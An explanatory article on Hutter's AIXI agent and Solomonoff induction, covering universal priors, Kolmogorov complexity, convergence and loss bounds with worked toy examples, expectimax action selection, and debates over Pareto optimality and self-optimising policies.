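# AIXI, universal induction and whether general intelligence can be learned from raw data

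## What it would mean to learn from raw data

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000. It bears on whether a learner that receives only a stream of symbols, and doesn't know what they stand for, could learn to predict and act well in any world. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every explanation of its observations that a computer program could express, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but many people cite it as proof that raw observations and enough computation could in principle produce general intelligence. Much of the disagreement about AIXI is over how much it matters that this is possible in principle.

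Hutter deliberately ignored limits on computation. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) points out that unlimited computing power would not make artificial intelligence trivial. It would make perfect chess trivial, because a machine could examine every line of play, but it would not settle how to drive a car or survive in nature, because nobody has written down exactly what problem a driver or an animal is solving. Hutter offers AIXI as the missing definition.

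In this theory, "any world" means any computable environment, one whose responses some program could generate. The environment can include chance events, as long as a program could compute their probabilities. Hutter (2005), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, takes modern physics as strong evidence that the real world meets this condition in the respects that matter. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, call the underlying conjecture widely accepted but disputed. Their example of a dissenter is Roger Penrose, who has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new and possibly incomputable physics.

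### Sensory streams, text and interaction

Raw data here means observations that reach a learner as an uninterpreted stream of symbols, with no labels, categories or rules from a designer. The founding paper of the field, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964), argues that confining the learner to a string of symbols is hardly a restriction, because almost every problem of induction, and perhaps every one, can take the form of extending a very long sequence that already contains all the relevant information.

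Ray Solomonoff had been pressing this point since the 1956 Dartmouth summer conference. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) recounts an exchange there with John McCarthy, one of the organisers. McCarthy thought that every mathematical problem could be stated as "given a machine and a desired output, find the input that produces it". Solomonoff offered a problem that did not seem to fit: given the beginning of a sequence, predict how it continues. McCarthy then wondered whether one could find a machine that produced the beginning, let it run on, and take its further output as a reasonable prediction. The conversation stalled there. Solomonoff's eventual theory is close to McCarthy's suggestion, applied to all possible machines at once.

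People use "raw data" to mean at least three different things, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

One is an unprocessed sensory stream. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, gives the example of a robot with three years of webcam footage that has to predict what it will see next. Nothing in the bits marks off one object from another, or indicates that there are objects. The learner has to find such regularities for itself or predict without them. (Even here a designer has had some influence, since somebody chose the camera, its resolution and where to point it.)

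Human-written text is formally also a string of symbols, and the theory treats it like any other. Gács and Vitányi note that Solomonoff's 1960 report opens with a passage of English text as its example of a long sequence. Hutter later created a prize for lossless compression of Wikipedia text (Cartesian Cafe podcast, 2024). Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large language model on internet-scale data can count as a resource-bounded approximation of the ideal Solomonoff described.

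The people who wrote the training text had already done much of the learning. The word "planet" reflects a category that astronomers took centuries to develop. A physics textbook contains the laws of motion, so a learner that compresses it well gets those laws from someone who already knew them. If a system starts with meaningless symbols and ends up answering questions about physics, that is fair evidence that a learner can recover structure nobody labelled for it, but weaker evidence that the same learner could have recovered the physics from webcam video.

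An interactive stream, the kind of data AIXI receives, also includes the learner's own actions and the rewards that follow them. The learner's actions partly determine what it observes, so it can run experiments, though it may fail to run the ones it needs. Recordings of somebody else's behaviour are sometimes a poor substitute. Genewein and colleagues caution that third-person observations can lack the causal information that decision-making requires.

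Rewards do not fit easily with the idea of raw data, because their meaning is fixed in advance. Hutter divides AIXI's input into an ordinary observation and a reward because humans will in the end be the environment that the agent communicates with, and, he writes, "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". AIXI has to learn how to get a high reward, but not that a high reward is desirable.

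### Probabilities, programs and the agent loop

The theory needs a handful of ideas from probability and computer science. None of them is difficult on its own.

*Bayes' rule* is the standard way to revise a probability when evidence comes in. It multiplies each hypothesis's initial probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so they sum to one. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and it lands heads three times in a row. That result has a probability of 1 if the coin is two-headed and 1/8 if it is fair, so the probability that the coin is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 8/9.

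The starting weights, called the *prior*, affect the conclusion. If only one coin in a thousand is two-headed, the probability of a trick coin is still below one per cent after the same three heads. Hutter observes that Bayes' rule provides no way to choose a prior. Physicists can sometimes use symmetry, for example by assigning equal probability to the six faces of a die. For the messy domains of artificial intelligence, Hutter argues that only Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, is general enough to supply a prior in every situation.

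To use Occam's razor in a calculation, you need a measure of simplicity, and the theory takes its measure from computing. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. A *universal Turing machine* can imitate any other Turing machine, given a suitable program. A phone that can run a calculator or a map is a rough everyday equivalent, although its memory is limited. The theory fixes one universal machine, the reference machine, and treats every program for it as a hypothesis about where the data come from. For example, a program that simulates planetary orbits and prints the nightly position of Mars is a hypothesis about a stream of astronomical readings.

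*Program length* is the number of bits (0s and 1s) in the program. The Solomonoff prior gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, so each additional bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets roughly one in a million. These are also the chances of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. Even very long programs keep some weight, which Hutter connects with the Greek philosopher Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations. Solomonoff induction uses Bayes' rule to make predictions from this prior.

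The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. A million alternating bits (010101 and so on) have low complexity, because a very short program can print them by repeating "01" half a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. There are far fewer short programs than sequences of that length, so fewer than one such sequence in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence. The first million binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but their complexity is low because a short program can calculate them.

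Hutter notes that changing the reference machine changes K by only a limited amount, however long the object is, and that no program can calculate K for every object. A search can find shorter and shorter programs for an object, which lowers the estimate of K, but there is no general way to know that it has found the shortest one.

K also depends very little on how an object is encoded as symbols. Hutter notes that if a reversible computation converts one encoding into another, the complexity changes by no more than a constant. This is why the theory can assume so little about the format of a sensory stream, but it relies heavily on unlimited computation. An encrypted video, for example, is barely more complex than the original, since a program can store the plain video, the key and the encryption routine. Encryption therefore only slightly hinders Solomonoff's ideal predictor, whereas good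 encryption makes the video look like noise to any learner that has to finish its calculations.

*Log loss* measures how bad a probabilistic prediction was. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. If a forecaster announces an 80 per cent chance of rain and it rains, the loss is about 0.3 bits (using base-2 logarithms). If the forecaster had said 10 per cent, the loss would have been about 3.3 bits, and if the forecaster had said zero, it would have been infinite. Even the best possible predictor loses one bit per toss of a fair coin, so it is useful to subtract the loss of a predictor that knows the true process, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) does for Solomonoff's predictor.

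Log loss links prediction to compression. Once a predictor learns the pattern in the alternating sequence, its loss per symbol falls to almost nothing, while its losses on the coin tosses add up to about a million bits. In both cases, the total loss is close to the length of the best compressed version of the sequence. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes training a model to minimise log loss as a way of learning to compress observations. There is a prize for compressing Wikipedia because, in this framework, better compression is better prediction.

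So far the learner has only observed, but in the *agent loop* it also acts. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment (everything outside the agent) returns an observation and a numerical reward. Hutter's book gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. Rewards can be sparse. In chess, for example, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. A *policy* is a rule that fixes the agent's action for every possible history, and the agent aims to follow the policy that collects the most total reward.

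In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the 2000 paper that introduced AIXI, Hutter explains that the agent starts with no information about the rules of a game such as chess and must learn them as it plays. He also distinguishes passive problems from active ones. Weather forecasting is passive because a forecast doesn't affect the weather, and such problems reduce to predicting a sequence. Chess is active because each move changes what the player will face next, and Hutter holds that active problems cannot be reduced to prediction.

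### Where the theory came from

Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he also discussed induction with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose attempt at a logical theory of probability he hoped to improve on. He set out his own theory in a 1960 report and a two-part paper in 1964. He used complexity only as a means of obtaining a prior. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov independently reached the same measure, now called Kolmogorov complexity, in 1963–64 through information theory and randomness; Gregory Chaitin was its third inventor. According to Gács and Vitányi, Solomonoff's work attracted little notice until Kolmogorov began to cite it in 1968. In 1978 Solomonoff published the theory's key theorem, which limits his predictor's total error for any computable source. In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi describes Solomonoff's achievement as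 a single distribution that can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions. He calls this a partial solution to the old problem of where priors come from. Hutter's 2000 paper combined Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory, the study of rational choice, to make an agent, and his 2005 book developed the theory in full. The textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) introduces the mathematics more gently and describes the practical approximations that researchers had built in the meantime.

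There is no serious dispute about the theorems on prediction, but there is about what they show about learning. Critics doubt that a learner given a particular reference machine and prior really begins with no knowledge. They also doubt that proofs about a predictor that nobody can run, and that observes a world it is not part of, reveal much about machines that must compute, act and survive inside one. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff himself summarises a 2003 report of his as holding that good predictions usually require a different universal distribution for each problem domain.

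## How Solomonoff induction predicts, and what its guarantee says

Solomonoff's predictor is based on the probability that the reference machine, when it runs a program chosen by coin tosses, produces output that begins with the data seen so far. Coin tosses are much more likely to produce a particular short program than a particular long one, so a sequence that some short program can generate is far more likely to appear than a patternless sequence of the same length.

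### From coin tosses to predictions

The reference machine is called a monotone machine. It reads its input and writes its output from left to right, and does its working on a separate tape. It can never erase output, so the output can only grow as more input arrives. It doesn't have to halt, which suits a stream of observations with no fixed end. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) defines the Solomonoff prior probability of a string x, written M(x), as the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its input is uniformly random.

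Coin tosses produce any particular program of length n with probability 2^(−n), so M(x) is a sum:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum must not count the same program twice. If the machine prints x after reading ten bits, the output of both eleven-bit extensions also begins with x, but they shouldn't count as further programs. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, excludes them by counting a program only if dropping its last bit would leave a program whose output does not begin with x.

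*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) derives the same weights without assuming a preference for simplicity. Suppose that some program of at most 20 bits governs the world, and that every 20-bit string is equally probable. There are 1,024 ways to pad a 10-bit program to 20 bits but only 32 ways to pad a 15-bit program, so the 10-bit program gets 32 times the weight. The *Treatise* presents this as a justification of Occam's razor, but Sterkenburg (2026), in a chapter also called *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that the preference for simplicity contributes anything to the theory's results.

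If the data so far are x, the predicted probability that the next symbol is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. This is equivalent to discarding every program whose output doesn't match the data, then calculating the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

The shortest programs contribute most of the sum, so M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)). Hutter (2005) warns against treating the two as interchangeable in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*. The proofs about M need the probabilities of successive symbols to multiply exactly to the probability of the whole string, and 2^(−K) does not have that property.

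### A machine small enough to work through

A toy example uses a machine that does only three useful things. If its input begins with 00, it copies all later input bits to the output. If the input begins with 010, it prints ones for ever, and if it begins with 01100, it prints 101010 and so on for ever. After any other opening, it keeps running without printing anything. This machine is far from universal, but the calculation works the same way as for a universal one.

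Copying random bits amounts to tossing a fair coin. The machine therefore contains three hypotheses: a fair coin with weight 1/4, "all ones" with weight 1/8, and "alternating, starting with one" with weight 1/32. Suppose the data are 1111. "All ones" assigns every symbol a probability of 1, so its contribution stays at 1/8. The coin's contribution halves with each symbol. "Alternating" predicts a 0 as the second symbol, so its contribution falls to zero at that point.

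| Data so far | All ones | Fair coin | Alternating | M (total) | Total log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 9/32 | 1.83 |
| 11 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0 | 3/16 | 2.42 |
| 111 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0 | 5/32 | 2.68 |
| 1111 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 0 | 9/64 | 2.83 |

After four ones, "all ones" has a weight of 1/8 out of a total of 9/64, so its posterior probability is 8/9 and the coin's is 1/9. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is 8/9 plus half of 1/9, or 17/18.

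A predictor that used the rule from the start would have lost nothing, so the mixture's excess loss so far is 2.83 bits. If the ones continue, the excess loss approaches 3 bits but never reaches it, because the coin's contribution keeps M above 1/8. Three bits is the length of the program 010, which equals minus the base-2 logarithm of its weight.

### Programs that fall silent

On the toy machine, the probability that the output begins with 1 is 9/32, and the probability that it begins with 0 is 4/32. The remaining 19/32 is the probability that the input produces no output.

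A universal machine loses probability in this way after every string. Some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. They count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). A *semimeasure* is a function that can lose probability as strings get longer, but never gain it.

No general procedure can filter out the silent programs, because none can distinguish a program that will never print again from one that is merely slow. Sterkenburg treats semimeasures as a formal necessity because a mechanical procedure can list all monotone machines but cannot list all and only the computable probability distributions. Some authors have tried to interpret the lost probability, for instance as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg objects that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that a stream of symbols can encode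 anything, since the stream could then also encode the end of the world.

Solomonoff's own remedy was to rescale at each step so that the probabilities of the next bit being 0 or 1 sum to one. On the toy machine, rescaling raises the first prediction from 9/32 to 9/13 and cuts the total loss on 1111 from 2.83 bits to 1.53. Solomonoff holds that the rescaled predictor's errors can shrink much faster. However, Hutter notes that a program can approach M from below, through estimates that only rise, and that rescaling destroys this property. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) describes another version, which removes the contribution of every program that fails to produce an infinite string. None of the three versions is computable.

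### The same predictor as a mixture

All the programs in the sum are deterministic, but the toy machine still includes a fair coin because its random input both selects the instruction and supplies the coin flips. The copying instruction outputs 1111 only if the input is 00 followed by 1111. We can treat this input as a six-bit program with a weight of 1/64, or treat 00 as a hypothesis with a weight of 1/4 that gives 1111 a probability of 1/16, for a product of 1/64 again.

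The same holds for a universal machine. If the input begins with the code for some machine T, the universal machine imitates T on whatever input follows. That input is random, so T's output follows a probability distribution of its own, which we can write P_T. Adding up over all machines gives

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of T's code) × P_T(x) over all monotone machines T.

This is a Bayesian mixture in which each machine is a hypothesis, with a prior weight that depends on the length of its code. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) contains the lemma that these machines correspond exactly to the semimeasures that a program can approach from below, which include all computable probability distributions. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, summarises that paper's result as showing that the coin-toss and mixture definitions yield the same class of priors. If the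 machine is fixed and the weights must be exactly 2^(−K), however, the two versions agree only up to a constant factor.

The learner therefore doesn't need to decide in advance whether its world is deterministic. The *Treatise* compares this to standing in front of two doors, with a cat behind one and a dog behind the other. Each possible arrangement is definite, but someone unsure which is real will still make predictions like "60 per cent cat".

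### What dominance proves

A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. Applied to the mixture, this means that for every hypothesis ν with weight w, and for every string x,

M(x) ≥ w × ν(x).

This property is dominance, and the guarantees all follow from it. Being able to produce every sequence is not enough for them to hold. Young's example is a machine that only copies its input. It can output any sequence, but it gives a run of n zeros a probability of 2^(−n), so even after a million zeros it gives the next symbol a probability of only 1/2 of being zero.

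The bound on log loss takes three steps. A predictor's total log loss is the sum of minus the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the successive symbols. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, and their product is the probability of the whole string, so the mixture's total loss is −log M(x) and the hypothesis's is −log ν(x). The mixture's extra loss is therefore log(ν(x)/M(x)), and by dominance the ratio inside the brackets is at most 1/w. Hence

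extra loss of the mixture over ν ≤ −log w.

If a hypothesis has weight 2^(−K) in the mixture, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program, the mixture's total log loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most K bits, however long the sequence. With K = 1,000 and a sequence of a million symbols, that averages at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol.

Two more strings on the toy machine illustrate the bound. The string 1010 is consistent with both "alternating" and the coin. M is 3/64, and the loss is 4.42 bits, within the 5 bits allowed relative to "alternating". The string 1101 is consistent only with the coin. The mixture's loss is 6 bits and the coin's is 4, so the difference of 2 bits equals the bound for a hypothesis of weight 1/4.

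The proof does not depend on where the string came from, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks each symbol or no computable process could have generated the data. But the guarantee is relative to the hypotheses in the mixture. If none of them predicts a sequence well, the mixture may predict it badly too. Sterkenburg compares this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which tried to show that induction succeeds whenever success is possible, without showing that success is possible. Sterkenburg also questions whether Solomonoff's theory provides such a defence, because M is not itself one of the computable methods it is compared with.

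For a sequence that follows a definite rule, the bound on log loss also limits the number of mistakes. Suppose the symbols are 0 and 1 and the learner always guesses the one that M rates as more probable. Whenever the guess is wrong, M gave the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to the log loss. The total loss is at most the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. A learner predicting the binary digits of π therefore makes no more wrong guesses than that program has bits, and eventually stops making them. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) explain in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that one can't expect better with binary data, because each symbol reveals at most one bit about the rule.

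### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

Solomonoff's 1964 paper proposed four models of prediction, contained few rigorous results, and left open whether the first of its models was equivalent to the others. The 1978 theorem gave the theory a rigorous basis, and *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* credits it with justifying the use of the predictor on long sequences of low complexity.

The theorem is about worlds that involve chance. Suppose a computable probability distribution μ generates the symbols. At each step μ gives the next symbol some true probability of being 0, and M gives its own. Take the difference between the two, square it, average over the histories that μ might produce, and add up the results over all steps from the first to infinity. In Hutter's statement for binary data, the total is at most

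½ × ln 2 × K(μ), plus a constant that does not depend on μ.

An infinite series of non-negative terms has a finite total only if the terms shrink towards zero. So in every computable world, M's probabilities approach the true ones with probability 1.

The proof extends the argument about log loss. M's average extra loss over μ is the sum, over all steps, of the average penalty for using M's probability instead of μ's correct one. In natural logarithms, each step's penalty is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. The penalties sum to at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) × ln 2 in natural units, so the average squared differences sum to at most half that, which is the bound.

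For a world with a complexity of 1,000 bits, ignoring the additive constant, the expected total squared error over all time is at most about 347. On average, M's probabilities could therefore be wrong by 0.5 about 1,400 times, by 0.1 about 35,000 times, or by 0.01 about 3.5 million times. These figures depend on the reference machine, because the complexity K does.

The theorem as stated doesn't cover a coin whose bias is a number that no program can calculate. The *Treatise* argues that this exclusion matters little, because there are computable biases as close to the true one as you like. For continuous families of hypotheses, such as coins with every possible bias, the bound on the total error grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations.

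### What the guarantee leaves out

A limit on the total error does not determine when the errors occur. The theorem implies that errors on most bits must fall faster than 1/n, where n is the number of bits seen, but Solomonoff wrongly infers that this holds for every bit. Chernov and colleagues point out that because M is universal, nothing useful can be said about its accuracy at any particular step. For simpler problems, such as repeated independent draws from one source, statisticians can usually say that the error falls in proportion to 1/√n.

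A long run of ones illustrates the unevenness. After n ones, M assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)) to a 0 coming next, because a program that prints n ones and then a zero has to specify n. A million is simpler to specify than 982,093, so, as the *Treatise* observes, M gives a zero a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, although both probabilities are tiny.

Large errors can also return after a long period of success. Solomonoff considers a system that has answered many algebra questions, until its errors are small. When it then faces questions about linguistics, its errors jump. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a source that covers both subjects has a longer description than one that covers algebra alone, so the bound on total error was higher from the start. The learner normally doesn't know K(μ), so it can't tell from its past errors how much more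 error the bound allows.

The classical bound is sometimes far too loose. Chernov and colleagues consider a stream in which every observation is the same complicated picture, 512 by 512 pixels in full colour. The picture contains about 6.3 million bits, so the bound permits millions of errors, although any sensible predictor would expect the same picture again after a few repetitions. They prove a sharper bound on future errors, which depends on how complex the world is *given what the learner has already seen*. In this example, that complexity is close to zero after a single picture. But if the future is unlike the past, the history helps little and the new bound is nearly as loose as the classical one.

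M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, but they can still fail to converge on a set of sequences whose total probability is zero. Some of those sequences are random by the strictest standard definition, and on them M's probabilities can keep oscillating around the true ones.

Squared error and log loss also don't measure how much harm a mistake does. A forecast that is wrong by 20 percentage points counts the same whether somebody gets wet or a dam fails. The theory can take harm into account if someone specifies the losses. The *Treatise* gives the example of a patient with a 10 per cent chance of cancer, where missing a cancer has a loss of 1 and treating a healthy patient has a loss of 0.01. The expected loss is 0.009 with treatment and 0.1 without it, so the best decision is to treat the patient, even though they probably don't have cancer.

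Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that decisions based on such a mixture have a total expected loss close to that of decisions based on the true probabilities, and that no other predictor could have a significantly smaller bound. In the *Treatise*'s version, each loss is between 0 and 1, and the square roots of the two totals differ by at most √(2 × ln 2 × K(μ)). If K(μ) is 1,000 bits and decisions based on the true probabilities lose a total of a million, those based on the mixture lose at most about 7.6 per cent more. If decisions based on the true probabilities lose nothing, the bound still allows the mixture a total loss of about 1,386, equivalent to 1,386 of the worst possible outcomes. The bound is therefore reassuring for a learner that makes many small bets, but it doesn't rule out an early disaster that the learner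 could not survive.

These bounds do not depend on computing time. A program that needs a billion years to print each symbol has the same weight as an equally short program that prints instantly. Any predictor that people can run must therefore depart from M, and even small departures can greatly weaken the guarantee. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* considers a predictor whose log loss, on data drawn from the mixture itself, exceeds the ideal by at most η bits on average. In a particular world μ, its total squared error can be of the order of η × 2^K(μ), which doubles with each extra bit of complexity. The proof picks an opening sequence to which the mixture assigns very low probability and makes the predictor guess at random for a long time afterwards. This hardly affects the average loss, but the predictor does badly in a world that does begin that way. The additional error, averaged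 over worlds according to the prior, is only of the order of η.

It is harder to say whether the guarantee amounts to understanding, but M does more than predict the next symbol. It can also learn a general law, at least in the sense of coming to give that law a high probability. Laplace's rule of succession, an older method that treats all biases of a coin as equally likely, gives a probability of 5/6 to another 1 after four ones. But it gives zero probability to the ones continuing forever, no matter how many have appeared. The toy mixture gives that outcome a probability of 8/9. More generally, if a computable source never produces a white raven, M's probability that none will ever appear tends to 1.

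But the theorems concern only the probabilities of observations. The *Treatise* says that good prediction does not require the learner to identify the true hypothesis, and it regards predictive power as the main purpose of science. Suppose one program calculates the positions of the planets from the law of gravitation, and a longer one calculates exactly the same positions from a huge catalogue of epicycles, the circles upon circles of ancient astronomy. No observation will ever change the ratio of their weights. The prior favours gravitation, but the guarantee would also hold, with a larger constant, for a learner that had only the epicycle program.

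## How AIXI chooses actions, and in what sense it is optimal

Solomonoff's predictor works out what is likely to come next. AIXI uses the same kind of mixture to work out what is likely to follow each action it could take, and it picks the action with the best prospects. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent on one line:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

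Here k is the current cycle, m is the last cycle whose reward counts, and a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. The final sum covers every program q that prints exactly o₁r₁…oₘrₘ on the reference machine when given the actions a₁…aₘ, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out, starting at the right.

The sum over programs is Solomonoff's prior, adapted to a learner that acts. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and prints an observation and a reward after each one. As in prediction, only the programs that match the history so far count, and AIXI uses them to predict what different future actions could lead to. Hutter notes that the weights needn't sum to one, because dividing every action's total by the same number doesn't change which action is best.

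The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until cycle m. Past rewards don't appear in it, since no action can change them.

The rest of the formula alternates between two operations. Σ averages over what the environment might return, and max selects the action with the highest average. The calculation starts by finding the best last action for every history that could precede it. It then averages over the responses that could come just before, finds the best action one cycle earlier, and so works back to the present. Computer scientists call this expectimax search. A chess program looks ahead in a similar way, but it plans for the opponent's most damaging reply, whereas AIXI averages over the possible replies. AIXI then takes only the first action and repeats the whole calculation in the next cycle, with one more observation and reward. The number of histories grows very quickly. With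 two actions and two possible responses, there are more than a million after ten cycles.

### An example with two levers

Suppose an agent can pull a left lever or a right lever. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever always gives a reward of 1 in world A and 0 in world B, and the agent's prior assigns the two worlds equal weight.

With one pull left, the levers tie. The left lever pays 0.5 for certain, and the right lever pays 0.5 on average. With two pulls left, the choice of first lever matters:

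| Policy | Total in world A | Total in world B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left, then right | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Right, then left | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Right, then right | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, then right again if it paid, otherwise left | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Every plan that fixes both pulls in advance is worth 1. The last policy is worth 1.25 because the agent learns from the first pull which world it is in and can choose the second pull accordingly.

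This is why the formula has to alternate between averaging and maximising. If the agent chose both pulls first and averaged afterwards, the best it could expect would be 1. If it found the best pulls for each world separately and then averaged, it would expect 1.5, which only an agent that already knew its world could achieve. Alternating lets each action depend on what the agent has seen so far, but not on what it will see later.

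This agent tries the right lever because the information is worth having. It has no built-in curiosity, and Genewein and colleagues contrast it with agents that receive a bonus for novelty, whether or not the novelty is useful. AIXI explores only where it expects to gain from it, and stops once it is certain enough.

How readily an agent explores depends on its horizon and its prior, and under some priors AIXI never explores. With m pulls left, trying the right lever first is worthwhile if the weight of world A is more than 1/(m + 1). For AIXI, program lengths determine the weights. If the program for world A is d bits longer than the program for world B, the right lever is worth trying only if more than 2^d pulls remain, which means more than 8 pulls for three extra bits and more than 1,024 for ten.

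Someone also has to choose the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent plans. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1 per cycle. The first agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 cycles, but the second leads by 936 to about 900 after 1,000. A common alternative to a fixed final cycle is to discount, so that each reward counts for a little less than the one before. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent effectively plans about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter point out that for any such limit, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

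### Optimal under its own prior

Hutter claims to have strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". This is exactly true in one sense, because no policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. AIXI is defined to choose the actions that maximise that expectation.

AIXI may still do worse than another agent in a particular world. In world B, for example, an agent that always pulls the left lever earns more than one that tries the right lever first. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that agents with a good deal of built-in knowledge of Earth do better here than AIXI, and advises against riding in a car that AIXI is learning to drive.

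Legg and Hutter argue that an agent should be judged by what it could have expected. In their example, someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note, and any intelligent player has noticed the pattern by the thirteenth round. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in that round. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say "No" and survive, but Legg and Hutter hold that "Yes" was still the more intelligent answer.

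Hutter compares AIXI with the standard Bayesian solution to bandit problems, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates. Statisticians assume that all payout rates are equally likely, calculate the best strategy on that assumption, and widely regard the result as optimal. AIXI replaces this uniform prior with the Solomonoff prior. The comparison is fair, but in both cases the strategy is only as good as the prior. A uniform prior over one machine's payout rate assumes much less than a ranking of all computable worlds.

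### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a set of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. In the lever example with two pulls remaining, pulling the right lever twice is not Pareto optimal, because switching to the left lever after a zero gives the same total in world A and 0.5 more in world B.

Hutter proves in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that the best policy for a mixture is always Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A policy's expected reward under a mixture is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in the separate environments. Because every weight is positive, a policy that improved on the mixture's best policy in this way would have a higher weighted sum. But the best policy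 already has the highest weighted sum, so no such policy exists.

Hutter described Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, and AIXI's Pareto optimality became one of the standard results in its favour. Leike and Hutter then proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every policy, including acting at random or doing nothing, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

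Their proof starts with any policy and supposes that a rival does at least as well in every environment and better in some. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. An environment can reproduce this history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the original policy's action, and 0 forever otherwise. The original policy does better than its rival there, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if the policy is not, because its program only needs to store one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments".

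Suppose the lever example also includes a world C, where the right lever gives 0 on the first pull and 1 on the second, and the left lever always gives 0. In C, pulling right twice yields a total reward of 1, while the policy that switches to the left lever after a zero yields 0. Pulling right twice was clearly a mistake when A and B were the only worlds considered, but it is Pareto optimal once C is included.

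Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the theorem to any class that contains the computable environments. Smaller classes may have the same problem, because a buddy environment needs only finitely many internal states, as Leike and Hutter observe. AIXI's Pareto optimality is therefore not a reason to prefer it to other policies.

Hutter also proved a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality. If a policy earns more reward than AIXI in some environments, it must lose at least as much in others, with each gain or loss weighted by the environment's prior. This rules out most policies, but it only restates that AIXI has the highest expected reward under its own prior, so it adds no independent support.

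### Catching up with an agent that knows its world

It would be more impressive if AIXI's average reward approached that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. A policy is *self-optimising* in a class of environments if its average reward does this in every environment in the class.

No policy can do so in all computable environments. Hutter's example has two worlds and two possible first actions. In one world, the first action leads to "heaven", where every reward is 1, and the second leads to "hell", where every reward is 0. In the other world, the outcomes are swapped. Whichever action a policy takes first, it ends up in hell in one of the two worlds, and nothing it learns afterwards can get it out. In the lever example, by contrast, an agent that pulls the wrong lever first loses only 0.5 in reward.

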